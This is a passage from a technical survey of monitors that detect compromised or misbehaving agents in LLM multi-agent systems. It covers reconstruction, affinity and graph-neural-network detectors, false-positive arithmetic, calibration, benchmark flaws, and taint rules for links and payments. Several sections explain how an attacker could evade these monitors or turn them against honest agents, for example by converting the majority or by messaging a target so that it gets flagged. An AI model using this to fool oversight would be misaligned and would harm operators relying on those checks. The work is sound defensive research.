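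Contrast methods usually measure either reconstruction or affinity. A *reconstruction* method compresses each agent's features and links into a short vector, tries to rebuild the originals from it, and uses the error as the anomaly score. Because the short vector has room only for common patterns, unusual agents are harder to rebuild. An *affinity* method directly measures how similar an agent is to its neighbours and gives dissimilar agents high scores. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with two older detectors, DOMINANT (reconstruction) and TAM (affinity).

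Affinity to neighbours also fails on the star. Every link joins the attacker to an honest agent, so every agent differs from its neighbours by 0.8. Comparing each agent with the whole group solves this. With ten honest agents, the attacker differs from the others by 0.8 on average, and each honest agent by only 0.08.

But comparing an agent with its group is weaker once an attack succeeds. Suppose one attacker and four honest agents all talk to each other. Two agents that give the same answer have a similarity of 0.9, two that give different answers have a similarity of 0.2, and an agent's anomaly score is 1 minus its average similarity to the others. If the honest agents all give the same answer and the attacker gives a different one, the attacker scores 0.80 and each honest agent about 0.28, so the method correctly identifies the attacker.

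Then the attacker persuades three of the four honest agents. The fourth keeps its answer and now scores 0.80, while the attacker and its three converts score 0.28. The method inevitably flags the only agent that resisted, because the similarities form the same pattern as before and don't show which answer is right.

Reconstruction can fail in the same way if the detector learned what is normal from the infected group. A detector trained on clean conversations has a better reference, but it may still miss a fluent wrong answer to a question that was not in its training data.

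Contrast works best in the first round, when only the attacker is misbehaving. Propagation has more evidence to use in later rounds, once several agents near the attacker are misbehaving too.

### Learning from labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* trains a graph neural network on examples of attacks. After each round of conversation, it builds a graph in which each node holds an embedding of everything one agent has written so far, and each edge holds an embedding of the messages one agent has sent another. The network updates each agent's vector using the agent's own text, the text of the agents that send to it, and the messages on those edges. It then outputs a probability that the agent is under attack.

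The researchers generated training data by running conversations on random graphs, from sparse to fully connected, with some agents assigned the role of attacker. Training adjusts the network's weights to match the correct labels. The set of agents labelled as attacked starts with the original attackers and grows as their messages corrupt others. INFA-Guard instead separates attackers from infected agents.

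In the training conversations for *G-Safeguard*, misinformation spread along the edges. The network could therefore reduce its training error by learning that an agent receiving bad messages is more likely to turn bad, even though it has no built-in rule that neighbours are alike.

When the system flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing edges for the next round. The agent can still receive messages and respond, but no other agent reads its answers.

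### Learning from honest conversations

Labelled attacks are hard to get outside a laboratory, and the next attack may not resemble them, so Miao and colleagues train BlindGuard only on conversations without attacks. For each agent, BlindGuard places three vectors side by side: an embedding of the agent's latest response, the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole group. Because the three stay separate, the agent's own text is not lost in the average as it is in the star.

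Miao and colleagues train the detector with artificial anomalies, which they make by picking some honest agents at random and moving each one's embedding in a random direction by 80% of the embedding's length. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the new vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 to the original. Training then pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the altered ones away.

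Real attackers write fluent, purposeful text, and there is no particular reason for it to look like random noise. Miao and colleagues give this gap between real attacks and fake anomalies as their reason for training on similarity instead of training an ordinary classifier on the fakes.

In use, BlindGuard scores each agent by the negative of its average similarity to every agent in the group. It then flags the three highest scorers and cuts their links in both directions. It flags three because each experiment had exactly three compromised agents. This fixed quota flags three agents even if none are misbehaving, although Miao and colleagues also tried a version with a threshold.

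BlindGuard is trained on honest conversations but scores each agent against its current neighbours. Once enough agents are infected, most of an honest agent's neighbours are infected too, so it can still be flagged for disagreeing with them, even though the training data were clean.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which embeds both an agent's whole response and each token (a word or part of a word), because a single embedding of a long response can hide a few harmful words. A graph neural network adds information from neighbours at both levels. To limit over-smoothing, a *skip connection* then adds the original embedding back in, so the result still reflects the agent's own words.

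XG-Guard averages the agents' vectors to get a "theme" for the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It again trains only on normal conversations, learning to match agents with their own conversation's theme rather than the theme of a different conversation. This should help it detect attacks that change the subject, for instance to someone's personal details. A wrong answer to the question under discussion is closer to the theme, so it may be harder to catch.

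The token-level and response-level scores can disagree, because a few striking tokens may shift the token-level theme towards the attack. XG-Guard therefore multiplies the token scores by their covariance with the response scores before adding the two. If the two sets of scores rank agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and flips the sign of the token scores. The weighted token scores also indicate which words led to a flag, such as "find the personal details", though they sometimes highlight punctuation.

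This correction assumes that the response-level theme is sound, which requires most agents to be honest. If the honest answer is 0 and the attackers' answer is 1, three attackers in a group of eight put the theme at 0.375, which is 0.625 away from the attackers and 0.375 away from the honest agents. If the attackers convert two others, the theme moves to 0.625. The agents giving the attackers' answer are then 0.375 away, and the remaining honest agents are 0.625 away. Both levels could then single out the same wrong agents, and the covariance would not reveal the error.

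### Learning from the conversation itself

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) scores agents without using a separate set of honest conversations. It creates a new node for each agent in each round and draws edges from the agents that spoke in one round to those that read their messages in the next. A two-layer graph neural network summarises each round, and a second network combines the summaries over time. GUARDIAN then tries to rebuild the latest round's text embeddings and edges, and calculates anomaly scores from the errors.

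Another training term penalises the network for retaining too much detail, so that it keeps only the patterns that matter for the task. When every agent in a group talks to every other, they all have nearly the same links, so most of the useful evidence must come from the text.

In each round, GUARDIAN permanently removes the highest-scoring agent from the conversation. It then continues training on the rounds so far, without the agents it has removed. In one example, four agents work out how many red marbles are in a bag. GUARDIAN removes Agent 1, an attacker that answered 5.95, after the first round. After the second, it removes Agent 3, which answered 6 because of an honest algebra mistake. The remaining two agree on the correct answer, 8.

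The outcome was good, but the system did not distinguish an honest mistake from an attack. If the two agents that agreed had been wrong, the same procedure could have removed the one that was right.

### Assumptions, removal and later scores

The four systems differ in what they take to be normal and in what remains of a flagged agent:

| System | What it assumes | What happens to a flagged agent |
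|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | New attacks resemble the labelled ones; likeness between neighbours is learned | It stays, but other agents stop receiving its messages |
| BlindGuard | Honest agents resemble each other across the group and outnumber the rest | It loses its links in both directions |
| XG-Guard | Most agents are honest and keep to the conversation's theme | It loses its links in both directions |
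| GUARDIAN | An agent's text and links can be predicted from its neighbours and earlier rounds | It disappears from all later rounds and from training |

GUARDIAN relies most directly on similarity between neighbours. Its network blends each agent's features with those of its neighbours before reconstructing the agent's own features, so the error tends to be larger for an agent unlike its neighbours.

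Removing an agent changes the scores of those that remain. If three agents in the earlier group of five misbehave and two are honest, with the same similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the honest agents score 0.63 and the others 0.45, so the monitor removes an honest agent. The remaining honest agent now scores 0.80, although its behaviour hasn't changed, and the misbehaving agents fall to 0.33. If the monitor removes the second honest agent as well, the three misbehaving agents score 0.10 each and the group looks normal.

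The same arithmetic helps the monitor if the first removal is correct. With two misbehaving agents and three honest ones, removing one culprit raises the other's score from 0.63 to 0.80 and makes it easier to find. Removal therefore reinforces the first judgement, whether it was right or wrong. GUARDIAN's training adds to this, since a wrongly removed agent's answers no longer count towards what is normal. Keeping flagged agents in a separate record would at least let a reviewer check whether those agents had been right.

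Cutting links has milder effects. A flagged agent in *G-Safeguard* keeps answering, so the monitor can score it again and an infected agent has some chance to recover. But the agent's node includes its earlier text, so its old wrong answers still count against it after it corrects itself.

Propagation can leave honest agents under suspicion after the source of that suspicion is gone. If the monitor removes the attacker from the star and recalculates from the starting scores, every honest agent goes back to 0.1, but if it continues from the updated scores, they all keep the 0.5 they got from the attacker.

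### Checking a message before delivery

All four systems act only after an agent has produced harmful output, which is too late if the agent has already leaked a password. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before its recipient acts on it. It encodes every agent's role, memory, tools and history, attaches the new message to the recipient alone, and uses a graph neural network to simulate how the message's effects would spread. Each layer of the network represents one round of conversation. The simulation forecasts the agents' reactions only roughly, because it doesn't run their language models.

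A decoder trained on honest runs then tries to rebuild the simulated state of each agent and of the whole system. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for each type of error at its median in honest runs plus three times a robust measure of its spread. If any error exceeds its threshold, the detector blocks the message if it is a harmful one from outside. If someone altered a message between two agents, the detector discards it and has the sender write it again, without removing the sender from the group.

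Neighbours now determine where a message might do damage, and a link to a bad agent is no longer a reason to isolate anyone. The reference is a record of honest runs rather than the current majority, so a lone dissenter isn't automatically anomalous, though an unusual but honest task might be. Because a large error at any agent is enough to raise the alarm, an agent infected earlier could make a harmless message to another agent look dangerous. A version that checks several messages at once reduces this problem by checking each recipient's own error after the first alarm.

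Shi and colleagues justify the system-level check with a trial of six agents. An attack through one agent's tools changed no agent's state by more than 3%, but changed the combined state by 52%. They interpret this as amplification through communication, but the trial is weak evidence for that. If the combined state is a sum or average, such a gap is possible only when the agents' state vectors largely cancel out, leaving a total so small that even small changes alter it by a large percentage.

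*TopoSHIELD*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, scores both how risky each agent is and how readily each edge between agents could carry an attack.

### Tracing influence back from the answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes a method that needs no training and scores agents by their influence on the group's final answer. A separate language model reads each message alongside the recipient's next response and assigns +1 if the response builds on the message, −1 if the response contradicts it and 0 if the message contributed little.

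The calculation then works backwards from the last round, where an agent scores +1 if its answer matches the group's and −1 if it doesn't. To score an agent in an earlier round, the method multiplies the sign on the edge to each recipient of its message by that recipient's later score, then averages the products. Wu and colleagues average each agent's scores over all rounds and compare the result with every other agent's. They flag the agent if these differences average at least 1.5, out of a possible 2.

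For example, five agents read each other's answers over two rounds, and four answer A both times while one answers B. The lone agent gets −1 in the last round, and −1 in the first because four agents with scores of +1 contradicted it. The others each get +1 in both rounds. The lone agent's contradiction counts in their favour, since −1 × −1 = +1. The lone agent's difference from the others is 2 and everyone else's is 0.5, so the method flags the lone agent whether B was the attacker's answer or the correct one.

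The method can miss an attacker that persuades every other agent. Suppose one attacker says B and four honest agents say A in the first round, and all five say B in the second. The attacker averages +1. Each honest agent averages 0, because it gets −1 for the first round, when its answer persuaded nobody, and +1 for the second. Wu and colleagues also expect a successful attacker to stand out, because its influence inflates its score. But here its score is only 1 higher than the others', below the threshold of 1.5, so the method flags no one.

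After flagging an agent, the published method deletes its outgoing messages. According to Wu (2026), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (BPD)*, the method's accompanying code also switches the agent to "benign mode" before running the task again. This is easy in an experiment where the researchers wrote the malicious prompt, but an operator facing a real attack has no such switch and would have to restore the agent from a clean copy.

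## How often honest agents are flagged

Suppose a detector catches 90% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In the running example, where ten of 1,000 agents misbehave, it flags nine misbehaving agents and about 50 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that are misbehaving, is about 15%.

Catching all ten culprits at the same false positive rate would hardly help, because precision would still be only 17%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall from 5% to 0.9%. For nine in ten to be correct, it has to fall to 0.1%, which means flagging only one honest agent in the whole network.

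With the original detector, precision would be 67% if 100 of the 1,000 agents misbehaved and 92% if 400 did. If none did, all 50 flags would be wrong.

Repeated checks make false positives a bigger problem. If a monitor checks every agent once a day with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent from day to day, it flags 26% of honest agents at least once in 30 days. If it makes the same mistakes every day, it flags only 1% of honest agents, but those agents are permanently under suspicion.

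### How sure a monitor has to be

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the operator does with a flag. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is guilty, *c* the cost of acting against an honest agent, and *m* the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pm*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pm*, which rearranges to:

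*p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*)

Suppose a missed culprit does $5,000 of damage. If removing an honest agent costs $2,000 in failed work, the threshold for removal is a 29% chance of guilt (2,000/7,000). If reviewing an honest agent's logs costs $100, the threshold for review is about 2%. An agent with a 15% chance of being guilty is therefore well worth reviewing, but the operator shouldn't remove it yet.

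Here *m* includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the culprit read a poisoned document that other agents can still open, removing the culprit might prevent only half the damage. *m* is then $2,500 and the threshold for removal rises to 44%.

The 15% is also an average over all flagged agents. Those just above the cut-off are usually less likely to be guilty than those with the highest scores, so the rule needs a probability for each agent. Many detectors output a score that looks like a probability but depends on the share of attackers in the training data. Suppose 40% of the training agents were attackers and the detector's probabilities were accurate on that data. In a network where 1% of agents are attackers, the odds of guilt before any evidence are 1 to 99 instead of 2 to 3, or 66 times lower. An agent with a score of 90% then has about a 12% probability of being guilty.

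### What counts as one false positive

Like Zhou and colleagues, Pan and colleagues give no false positive rate for their detector, XG-Guard. Researchers who do report one don't all count the same thing.

In *MAStitch*, Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) count false positives per run rather than per agent. Their system uses one language model to compare each agent's log with its configured role and another to combine the findings into a verdict on the run. Each test had 200 runs, half of them benign. The false positive rate averaged 0.078, ranging from zero in the test of an attack that exhausts the system's resources to 0.31 in the test of insecure code.

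They also tested the detector from *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), which learns to reconstruct the logs of normal runs and flags those it reconstructs badly. Its false positive rate averaged 0.31 across the same six threats. A language model asked in a single prompt to judge the run had an average false positive rate of about 0.10, but it caught only 57% of the bad runs, compared with 88% for MAStitch.

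In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure results by counting agents. Their detector, AcMAS, uses the activations inside an agent's language model (the numbers the model computes as it writes) rather than the interaction graph. It flags an agent if its activations are too far from the average for normal behaviour. They compared AcMAS with graph detectors when agents answered in fixed rounds and when each agent acted as its tasks became ready.

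| Detector | Tested by | What the rate counts | Misbehaving share in the tests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAStitch | Vaknin and colleagues | Benign runs flagged | 50% of runs | 0.00–0.31 |
| LumiMAS | Vaknin and colleagues | Benign runs flagged | 50% of runs | 0.03–0.64 |
| AcMAS | Xu and colleagues | Honest agents flagged | 0–40% of agents | 0.04–0.07 |
| G-Safeguard, fixed rounds | Xu and colleagues | Honest agents flagged | 0–40% of agents | 0.20–0.26 |
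| G-Safeguard, no rounds | Xu and colleagues | Honest agents flagged | 0–40% of agents | 0.45–0.50 |
| BlindGuard, fixed rounds | Xu and colleagues | Honest agents flagged | 0–40% of agents | 0.30–0.35 |
| BlindGuard, no rounds | Xu and colleagues | Honest agents flagged | 0–40% of agents | 0.52–0.56 |

MAStitch's rate of 0.078 isn't comparable with AcMAS's 0.04 to 0.07. If a run has five honest agents and a monitor flags the run whenever any of them looks suspicious, a rate of 0.078 per run corresponds to about 0.016 per agent, assuming independent errors. If the operator instead treats every agent in a flagged run as a suspect, the rate per agent is also 0.078.

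The insecure-code test labeled a run benign if a code scanner found no vulnerability of medium or high severity. MAStitch flagged 31% of the runs labeled benign, but some of those flags may have been correct because the scanner could have missed a flaw.

Small tests also can't establish that the false-flag rate is very low. Zero false flags in 100 benign runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

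### From 96% precision to 19%

Attackers make up far more than 1% of the agents in these experiments. The next table shows precision recalculated for the running example, using Xu and colleagues' results for misleading prompts on commonsense questions and assuming that the detection and false positive rates stay the same.

| Detector | Fixed rounds? | Detection | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
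|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Yes | 95% | 4% | 96% | 19% |
| AcMAS | No | 94% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 82% | 20% | 72% | 4% |
| G-Safeguard | No | 55% | 45% | 42% | 1.2% |
| BlindGuard | Yes | 63% | 30% | 55% | 2.1% |
| BlindGuard | No | 42% | 52% | 31% | 0.8% |

Even with the best detector, about four in five flagged agents would be honest. Without fixed rounds, an agent flagged by BlindGuard would be slightly less likely to be guilty than one picked at random.

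The comparison puts the graph detectors at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues wrote the misleading prompts to resemble ordinary queries, and because G-Safeguard and BlindGuard were designed for agents that exchange messages in rounds. AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, which operators have for open-weight models but not for models they use through a vendor's interface.

AcMAS's reported figures may be somewhat flattering. Xu and colleagues set its threshold by maximising the F1 score, which combines precision and detection, on labelled data. This method favours a low threshold when attackers are common, because fewer honest agents can be flagged by mistake. They also averaged results over attack strengths from 0 to 40% and gave no separate false positive rate for the runs without attackers, which are closest to normal operation.

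### Three flags whatever happens

Pan and colleagues test XG-Guard with the same fixed quota used for BlindGuard, always labeling the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. They test it only on runs with attacks. In an attack-free group of eight agents, the quota would flag three honest agents, a false positive rate of 37.5%.

If a group contains exactly three attackers, as in BlindGuard's original tests, a quota of three flagged agents also hides overflagging. The detector flags one honest agent for each attacker it misses, and makes no mistakes if it ranks the agents perfectly. An operator can't set the quota this way because they don't know the number of attackers.

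XG-Guard's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.996, depending on the attack and the shape of the network. These values are high, but AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones no operator would use. If honest and misbehaving agents' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 has to flag about 35% of honest agents to catch 90% of misbehaving ones. Under the same assumption, the detector at the start of this section, with 90% detection and 5% false positives, would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

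### Does the graph add anything?

A graph detector may score well because attackers in the test are more active than honest agents. An active agent has more links and produces more text, so a model can appear to learn from the graph when it is only learning from activity.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its graphs join steps within a single run rather than separate agents, and its detectors identify failed runs rather than misbehaving agents, but the statistical problem is the same. The study measured how much AUROC improved when a model could use the dependencies between steps as well as the size of the run.

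On SWE-Gym, a set of 376 coding runs, the improvement from the graph features was 0.147 with a linear control for size. Failed runs tended to be shorter, but a straight line fitted the relationship between size and failure poorly. Because the graph features also vary with size, they captured what the line missed. When Zhao and colleagues used a spline, a flexible curve, instead of the line, the improvement fell to −0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to +0.015.

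The graph could still be useful on SWE-Gym despite that result. The interval allows for a small benefit, and boosted decision trees, another flexible method, gave an improvement of 0.039 in a slightly different calculation. Zhao and colleagues also treat these comparisons as exploratory. Still, most of the graph's apparent advantage depended on a poor control for size.

On 660 tau-bench runs, in which agents use tools to help customers, the improvement was 0.046 with the linear control and 0.045 with the spline. The choice of control made almost no difference because run size was a weak predictor of failure there. The graph seems to have helped, though even the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.665.

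More elaborate graph models did not clearly beat simpler methods. On SWE-Gym, an adapted version of G-Safeguard averaged 0.824 and a linear model with hand-built features averaged 0.819, a difference within the margin of error. An adapted version of GUARDIAN scored 0.767 without labels, while a general-purpose outlier detector that didn't use the graph scored 0.765.

Some graph detectors were also unstable. Their neural networks start from random weights, and changing only the random seed shifted their scores 12 to 22 times as much as it shifted G-Safeguard's. One of them had the highest score, 0.850, with a single seed, but its average over 20 seeds was lower.

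*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on individual actions by agents working through escape-room puzzles. Each step had a known correct answer, so the researchers could label 17,180 actions without human judgement, and 19.7% of them were wrong. XGBoost, which uses tabular features such as text embeddings and token counts, had an AUROC of 0.88. G-Safeguard had 0.83, and the older graph detectors DOMINANT and TAM had 0.70 and 0.42.

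So a detector without a graph did best on this benchmark too. But the benchmark's labels count an arithmetic mistake as an anomaly, even though an agent that makes one is still honest in the sense used here. The benchmark measures how well detectors find errors, which is only part of finding misbehaviour.

Ma and colleagues also found that the first error in a chain is harder to detect than the errors that follow. Detection was up to 4 percentage points lower for first errors than for similar actions overall. Fully supervised detectors did 12 points better on errors in the middle of a chain than they did overall. An operator who removes flagged agents may therefore remove those that inherited a mistake and leave the one that introduced it.

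*GAMMAF* (2026) describes an open-source benchmarking platform that generates synthetic interactions between agents and evaluates graph detectors on them. A common platform helps researchers compare detectors under the same conditions. Synthetic data could also easily supply many attack-free runs, but a low false positive rate on synthetic honest agents may not carry over to real ones.

### False alarms that arrive together

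An average false positive rate gives little information about how false positives are distributed among agents. Suppose an honest security agent quotes a phishing email to warn its ten contacts. A detector that misclassifies the quotation as an attack and spreads suspicion along edges will also raise the contacts' scores, so one error could produce 11 false flags.

This can also happen to agents that aren't neighbours. In a two-layer graph neural network, the scores of two agents up to four links apart can draw on the same agent's data. In a randomly linked network of 1,000 agents with ten contacts each, nearly every pair is that close, although the scores of distant agents have very little data in common. All the agents' scores share an input if the detector compares each agent with the group average, or if a model update changes how every agent writes.

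Suppose there are 1,000 honest agents and the false positive rate is 1%. The average number of false flags per check is ten, whether or not the errors are related. If every pair of flags has a correlation of ρ, the variance is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of agents and *p* is the false positive rate. With independent errors, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is 9.9 × 50.95, or about 504, and the standard deviation is about 22.

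A correlation of 0.05 means that once the detector has flagged one honest agent, the chance that it flags any other given honest agent rises from 1% to about 6%. The number of false flags can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 22 around a mean of ten implies that many checks produce few or no false flags and a few produce very many. In one standard model of such data, the beta-binomial, nearly half of all checks produce no false flags and about one in 20 produces more than 50. A team that can review 20 agents a day would often have none to review and would occasionally have far more than it could handle.

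The large figure requires errors to be somewhat correlated across the whole network. If each agent's errors were correlated only with its ten direct contacts' errors, again at 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 4. Shared neighbours alone therefore have a limited effect in a sparse network. They have a larger effect in a dense group or around a hub, and a common cause that affects every agent can have the largest effect.

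In Xu and colleagues' tests on commonsense questions, G-Safeguard's false positive rate averaged 0.20 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Because a rate can't be negative, a spread that large means that many runs had rates near zero while some had very high ones. Part of the variation may come from differences in the number of attackers, but an operator would still have to deal with it.

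### Setting a threshold on related scores

An operator might choose a threshold by scoring 1,000 honest agents and finding the level that only 1% of them exceed. If the scores are correlated as in the example, those agents provide only as much information as 1,000/51, or about 20, independent ones, which is far too few to estimate a 1% rate. Fifty separate runs of 20 agents would be much better, since the 1,000 agents would provide as much information as about 500 independent ones if errors are correlated only within a run.

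Another approach is to control the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from each agent's *p*-value, the probability that an honest agent would score at least as high. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% among 1,000 agents, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.1/1,000, and flags the *k* agents with the smallest *p*-values. For example, it flags ten agents if all ten have *p*-values of 0.001 or less.

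This adjusts for the number of agents, but the guarantee covers only the average over many checks. Suppose a network has no attackers, and a monitor flags nobody on nine days out of ten and 50 honest agents on the tenth. The share of flags that are false is zero on nine days and 100% on the tenth, which averages to exactly the 10% target.

The basic guarantee also requires independent *p*-values or certain kinds of positive dependence between them. Contrast scores may not qualify, because one agent can look more normal when another looks less so. Another version works under any dependence, but with 1,000 agents it divides the target by about 7.5 and so misses more culprits.

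**Conformal calibration** gives the *p*-values without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The operator sets aside honest agents that the detector did not train on, then counts how many of them score at least as high as the agent under suspicion. The *p*-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of calibration agents plus one. If an agent scores higher than all 999 calibration agents, its *p*-value is 1/1,000.

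The number of calibration agents limits what the method can find. With only 99, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.01. The procedure above could then flag agents only if at least 100 of them had that value, so it would miss all ten culprits in the running example even if the detector ranked them perfectly.

The *p*-values are valid only if an honest agent under test is *exchangeable* with the calibration agents, meaning that its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. This can hold even though scores in a graph are related, if the operator picks the calibration agents at random from the honest agents in the same network and the detector treats them exactly like the others. But the operator rarely knows which agents in a live network are honest, and so calibrates on earlier attack-free runs instead.

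That breaks exchangeability for the agents most at risk of guilt by association. In the star from the previous section, honest agents score 0.1 in a clean run, but averaging raises their scores to 0.5 when an attacker is at the centre. A threshold of 0.2 would produce no false flags during calibration, then flag every honest agent in contact with the attacker.

A change of task can have the same effect without any attack. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS's baseline of normal behaviour from 100 benign records of agents answering commonsense questions, then tested it on agents that used tools. AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 benign records of the new task made no difference, but adding 200 cut the false positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 cut it to 7%. They suggest that an operator who notices the change could instead discard the old records and start again with only 50 to 100 new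 ones.

An operator can calibrate separately for each task or each kind of agent, such as orchestrators and helpers. This makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer calibration agents in each group. Calibrating on the honest neighbours of known attackers would address the star problem directly, but it requires staged attacks, and the result may not hold for a different attack.

### Honest agents that look like attackers

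A sound test needs attack-free runs and honest agents that resemble the attackers in everything except their misconduct. Without such agents, a detector can succeed by recognising some incidental feature of the attackers.

In their memory attack, Xu and colleagues prompt ordinary agents to work out the answer by interacting with others, but prompt the attacker to answer from the documents provided and then convince the others. A detector could therefore learn to recognise persuasion, which an honest agent with good evidence might also use. A better control would be an honest agent with the attacker's prompt and accurate documents.

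Honest agents and attackers in a test also need to be matched on activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that language models searching system logs for attacks flagged a lot of benign activity. The models' explanations suggest that they reacted strongly to unusual object names and high volumes of activity. If the attackers in a test are the busiest agents, a model that reacts to high activity will seem good at detecting attackers.

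Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give a good example of matched controls, although they were looking for unauthorised AI agents on company computers, not misbehaving ones. They paired AI agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a non-AI service. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, with 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, but without the twins the two rules would have looked much better than they were.

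In an interaction graph, each attacker should have an honest counterpart with the same role, base model and tools, and a similar number of contacts and messages. If the attacker is a hub, its counterpart should be one too. Some honest agents should also have as many links to attackers as the attackers have to each other. Agents that received a harmful request and refused it are especially useful for this.

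Matching can't cover every feature, so the tester should also run a control detector that uses activity but not edges. This control should be as flexible as the one Zhao and colleagues used. If the graph detector does no better than the control, there is no evidence that the edges help.

The labels need a separate check, because the order of a list can reveal them. In another part of *CatchBench*, the task was to find permissions that an agent didn't need. One of the six data sources always listed the necessary permission first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first entry found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms, without using their names. A multi-agent test would have the same flaw if it always listed the attackers last.

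Agents from the same run share a conversation, so the tester should keep them together, in either the training data or the test data, and calculate the margin of error from the variation between runs. The tester should also fix the threshold before the test begins.

An evaluation should report the false positive rate separately for honest agents with and without a misbehaving contact. In the running example, the overall rate is 5%, or 50 false flags, and about 86 honest agents have a misbehaving contact. If 43 of the false flags fell on those agents, their false positive rate would be 50%, while the rate for the other 904 honest agents would be under 1%.

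## Links and payments an agent did not choose

An honest agent can become linked to a misbehaving one without doing anything. If a fraudulent agent writes to 200 strangers, it alone adds 200 edges to the interaction graph. An undirected graph doesn't show who sent the messages. A directed edge shows who sent a message or payment, but not whether the recipient wanted it.

### Who made the link

An agent sends a link when it makes the first contact and receives one when another agent contacts it first. It accepts a received link by giving a response it could have withheld, such as taking on a job. An operator or orchestrator can also assign a link, in which case neither agent chose it.

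A link is evidence about an agent's conduct only to the extent that the agent's own decisions helped create it. An agent does not choose the links it receives, so they are not evidence that it misbehaves. In the running example, ten of 1,000 agents misbehave. If one of the ten sends a message to 200 others at random, about 1.8 of the recipients will be misbehaving, since nine of the other 999 agents are. That rate of 0.9% is the same as among the agents that got no message. If the sender prefers gullible targets, receiving a message is slight evidence of honesty.

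One exception is that a received message helps to predict misconduct when the sender writes mainly to accomplices. But this depends on whom the sender chooses to write to, which the sender can change. A fraudster that knows the monitor flags recipients can get a competitor flagged by sending it a message.

The recipient's response is better evidence. Suppose half of the misbehaving recipients accept the offer and a tenth of the honest ones do. On average, about 0.9 misbehaving agents and 20 honest ones accept, so an agent that accepts has a 4% chance of being a misbehaving one. That justifies reading its logs but not much more. The monitor also has to read the reply before counting it as acceptance, because many agents answer any message they receive, and the answer can be a refusal.

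Links an agent sends are usually the strongest evidence, because the agent chose the partner. But the agent may have been unable to tell what the partner was, or the partner may have induced the link. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which agents with a wallet bought financial data. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. In a payment graph, these overcharged agents would look like willing repeat customers of a dishonest seller.

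An assigned link, like those in the email assistant's fixed pipeline, reflects only the choices of whoever assigned it.

Social networks already use some of these distinctions to detect fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that evaluates a new account by whom it sends friend requests to and how those people respond. It reached an AUROC above 0.9 on accounts that had sent only a few requests. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) lowers an account's standing when other users give it negative feedback. In both systems the evidence counts against the account that sent the request, and receiving a stranger's request does not harm the recipient.

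### One tainted coin in ten

A payment is harder to handle than a message, because on most blockchains the recipient can't refuse it and the money mixes with whatever the recipient already had. Investigators of cryptocurrency theft have worked on this problem for more than a decade. They call money *tainted* if it comes from a crime, and they need a rule to decide which later payments are tainted too.

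*Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) defines the three main rules. Under the *poison* rule, any tainted input taints the whole output. The *haircut* rule also taints every output, but only in proportion to the tainted share of the input. *First in, first out* (FIFO) treats the wallet as a queue, so the coins that arrived first leave first and keep their own histories.

Suppose a wallet has received one stolen coin and nine clean ones, and its owner pays someone two coins:

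| Rule | Tainted coins in the payment of 2 | Tainted coins in the 8 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | 2 | 8 |
| Haircut | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| FIFO, if the stolen coin arrived first or second | 1 | 0 |
| FIFO, if it arrived third or later | 0 | 1 |

Under the poison rule, one stolen coin has become ten tainted coins. If the recipient already held eight clean coins, those become tainted too, bringing the total to 18 after a single payment. The haircut rule keeps the total at one but taints the same wallets. It therefore helps only if the monitor sets a minimum tainted share instead of flagging every wallet with any taint.

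*Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) applied two taint-tracking methods, poison and haircut, to a couple of major thefts from 2014. By 2017, more than 90% of the active wallets on the network were tainted, which made the flag useless for finding thieves. We should expect this result if suspicion passes along every edge with no limit.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues prefer FIFO, which they take from Clayton's case, an 1816 English judgment on disputed funds in a bank account. FIFO conserves the amount of taint without diluting it, and an investigator can run it backwards from a coin to its origin. *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020) rates FIFO as more precise than the other two but warns that the assumed order can be wrong. In the table, whether the payee holds a stolen coin depends only on when that coin arrived, not on whether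 the payee is honest.

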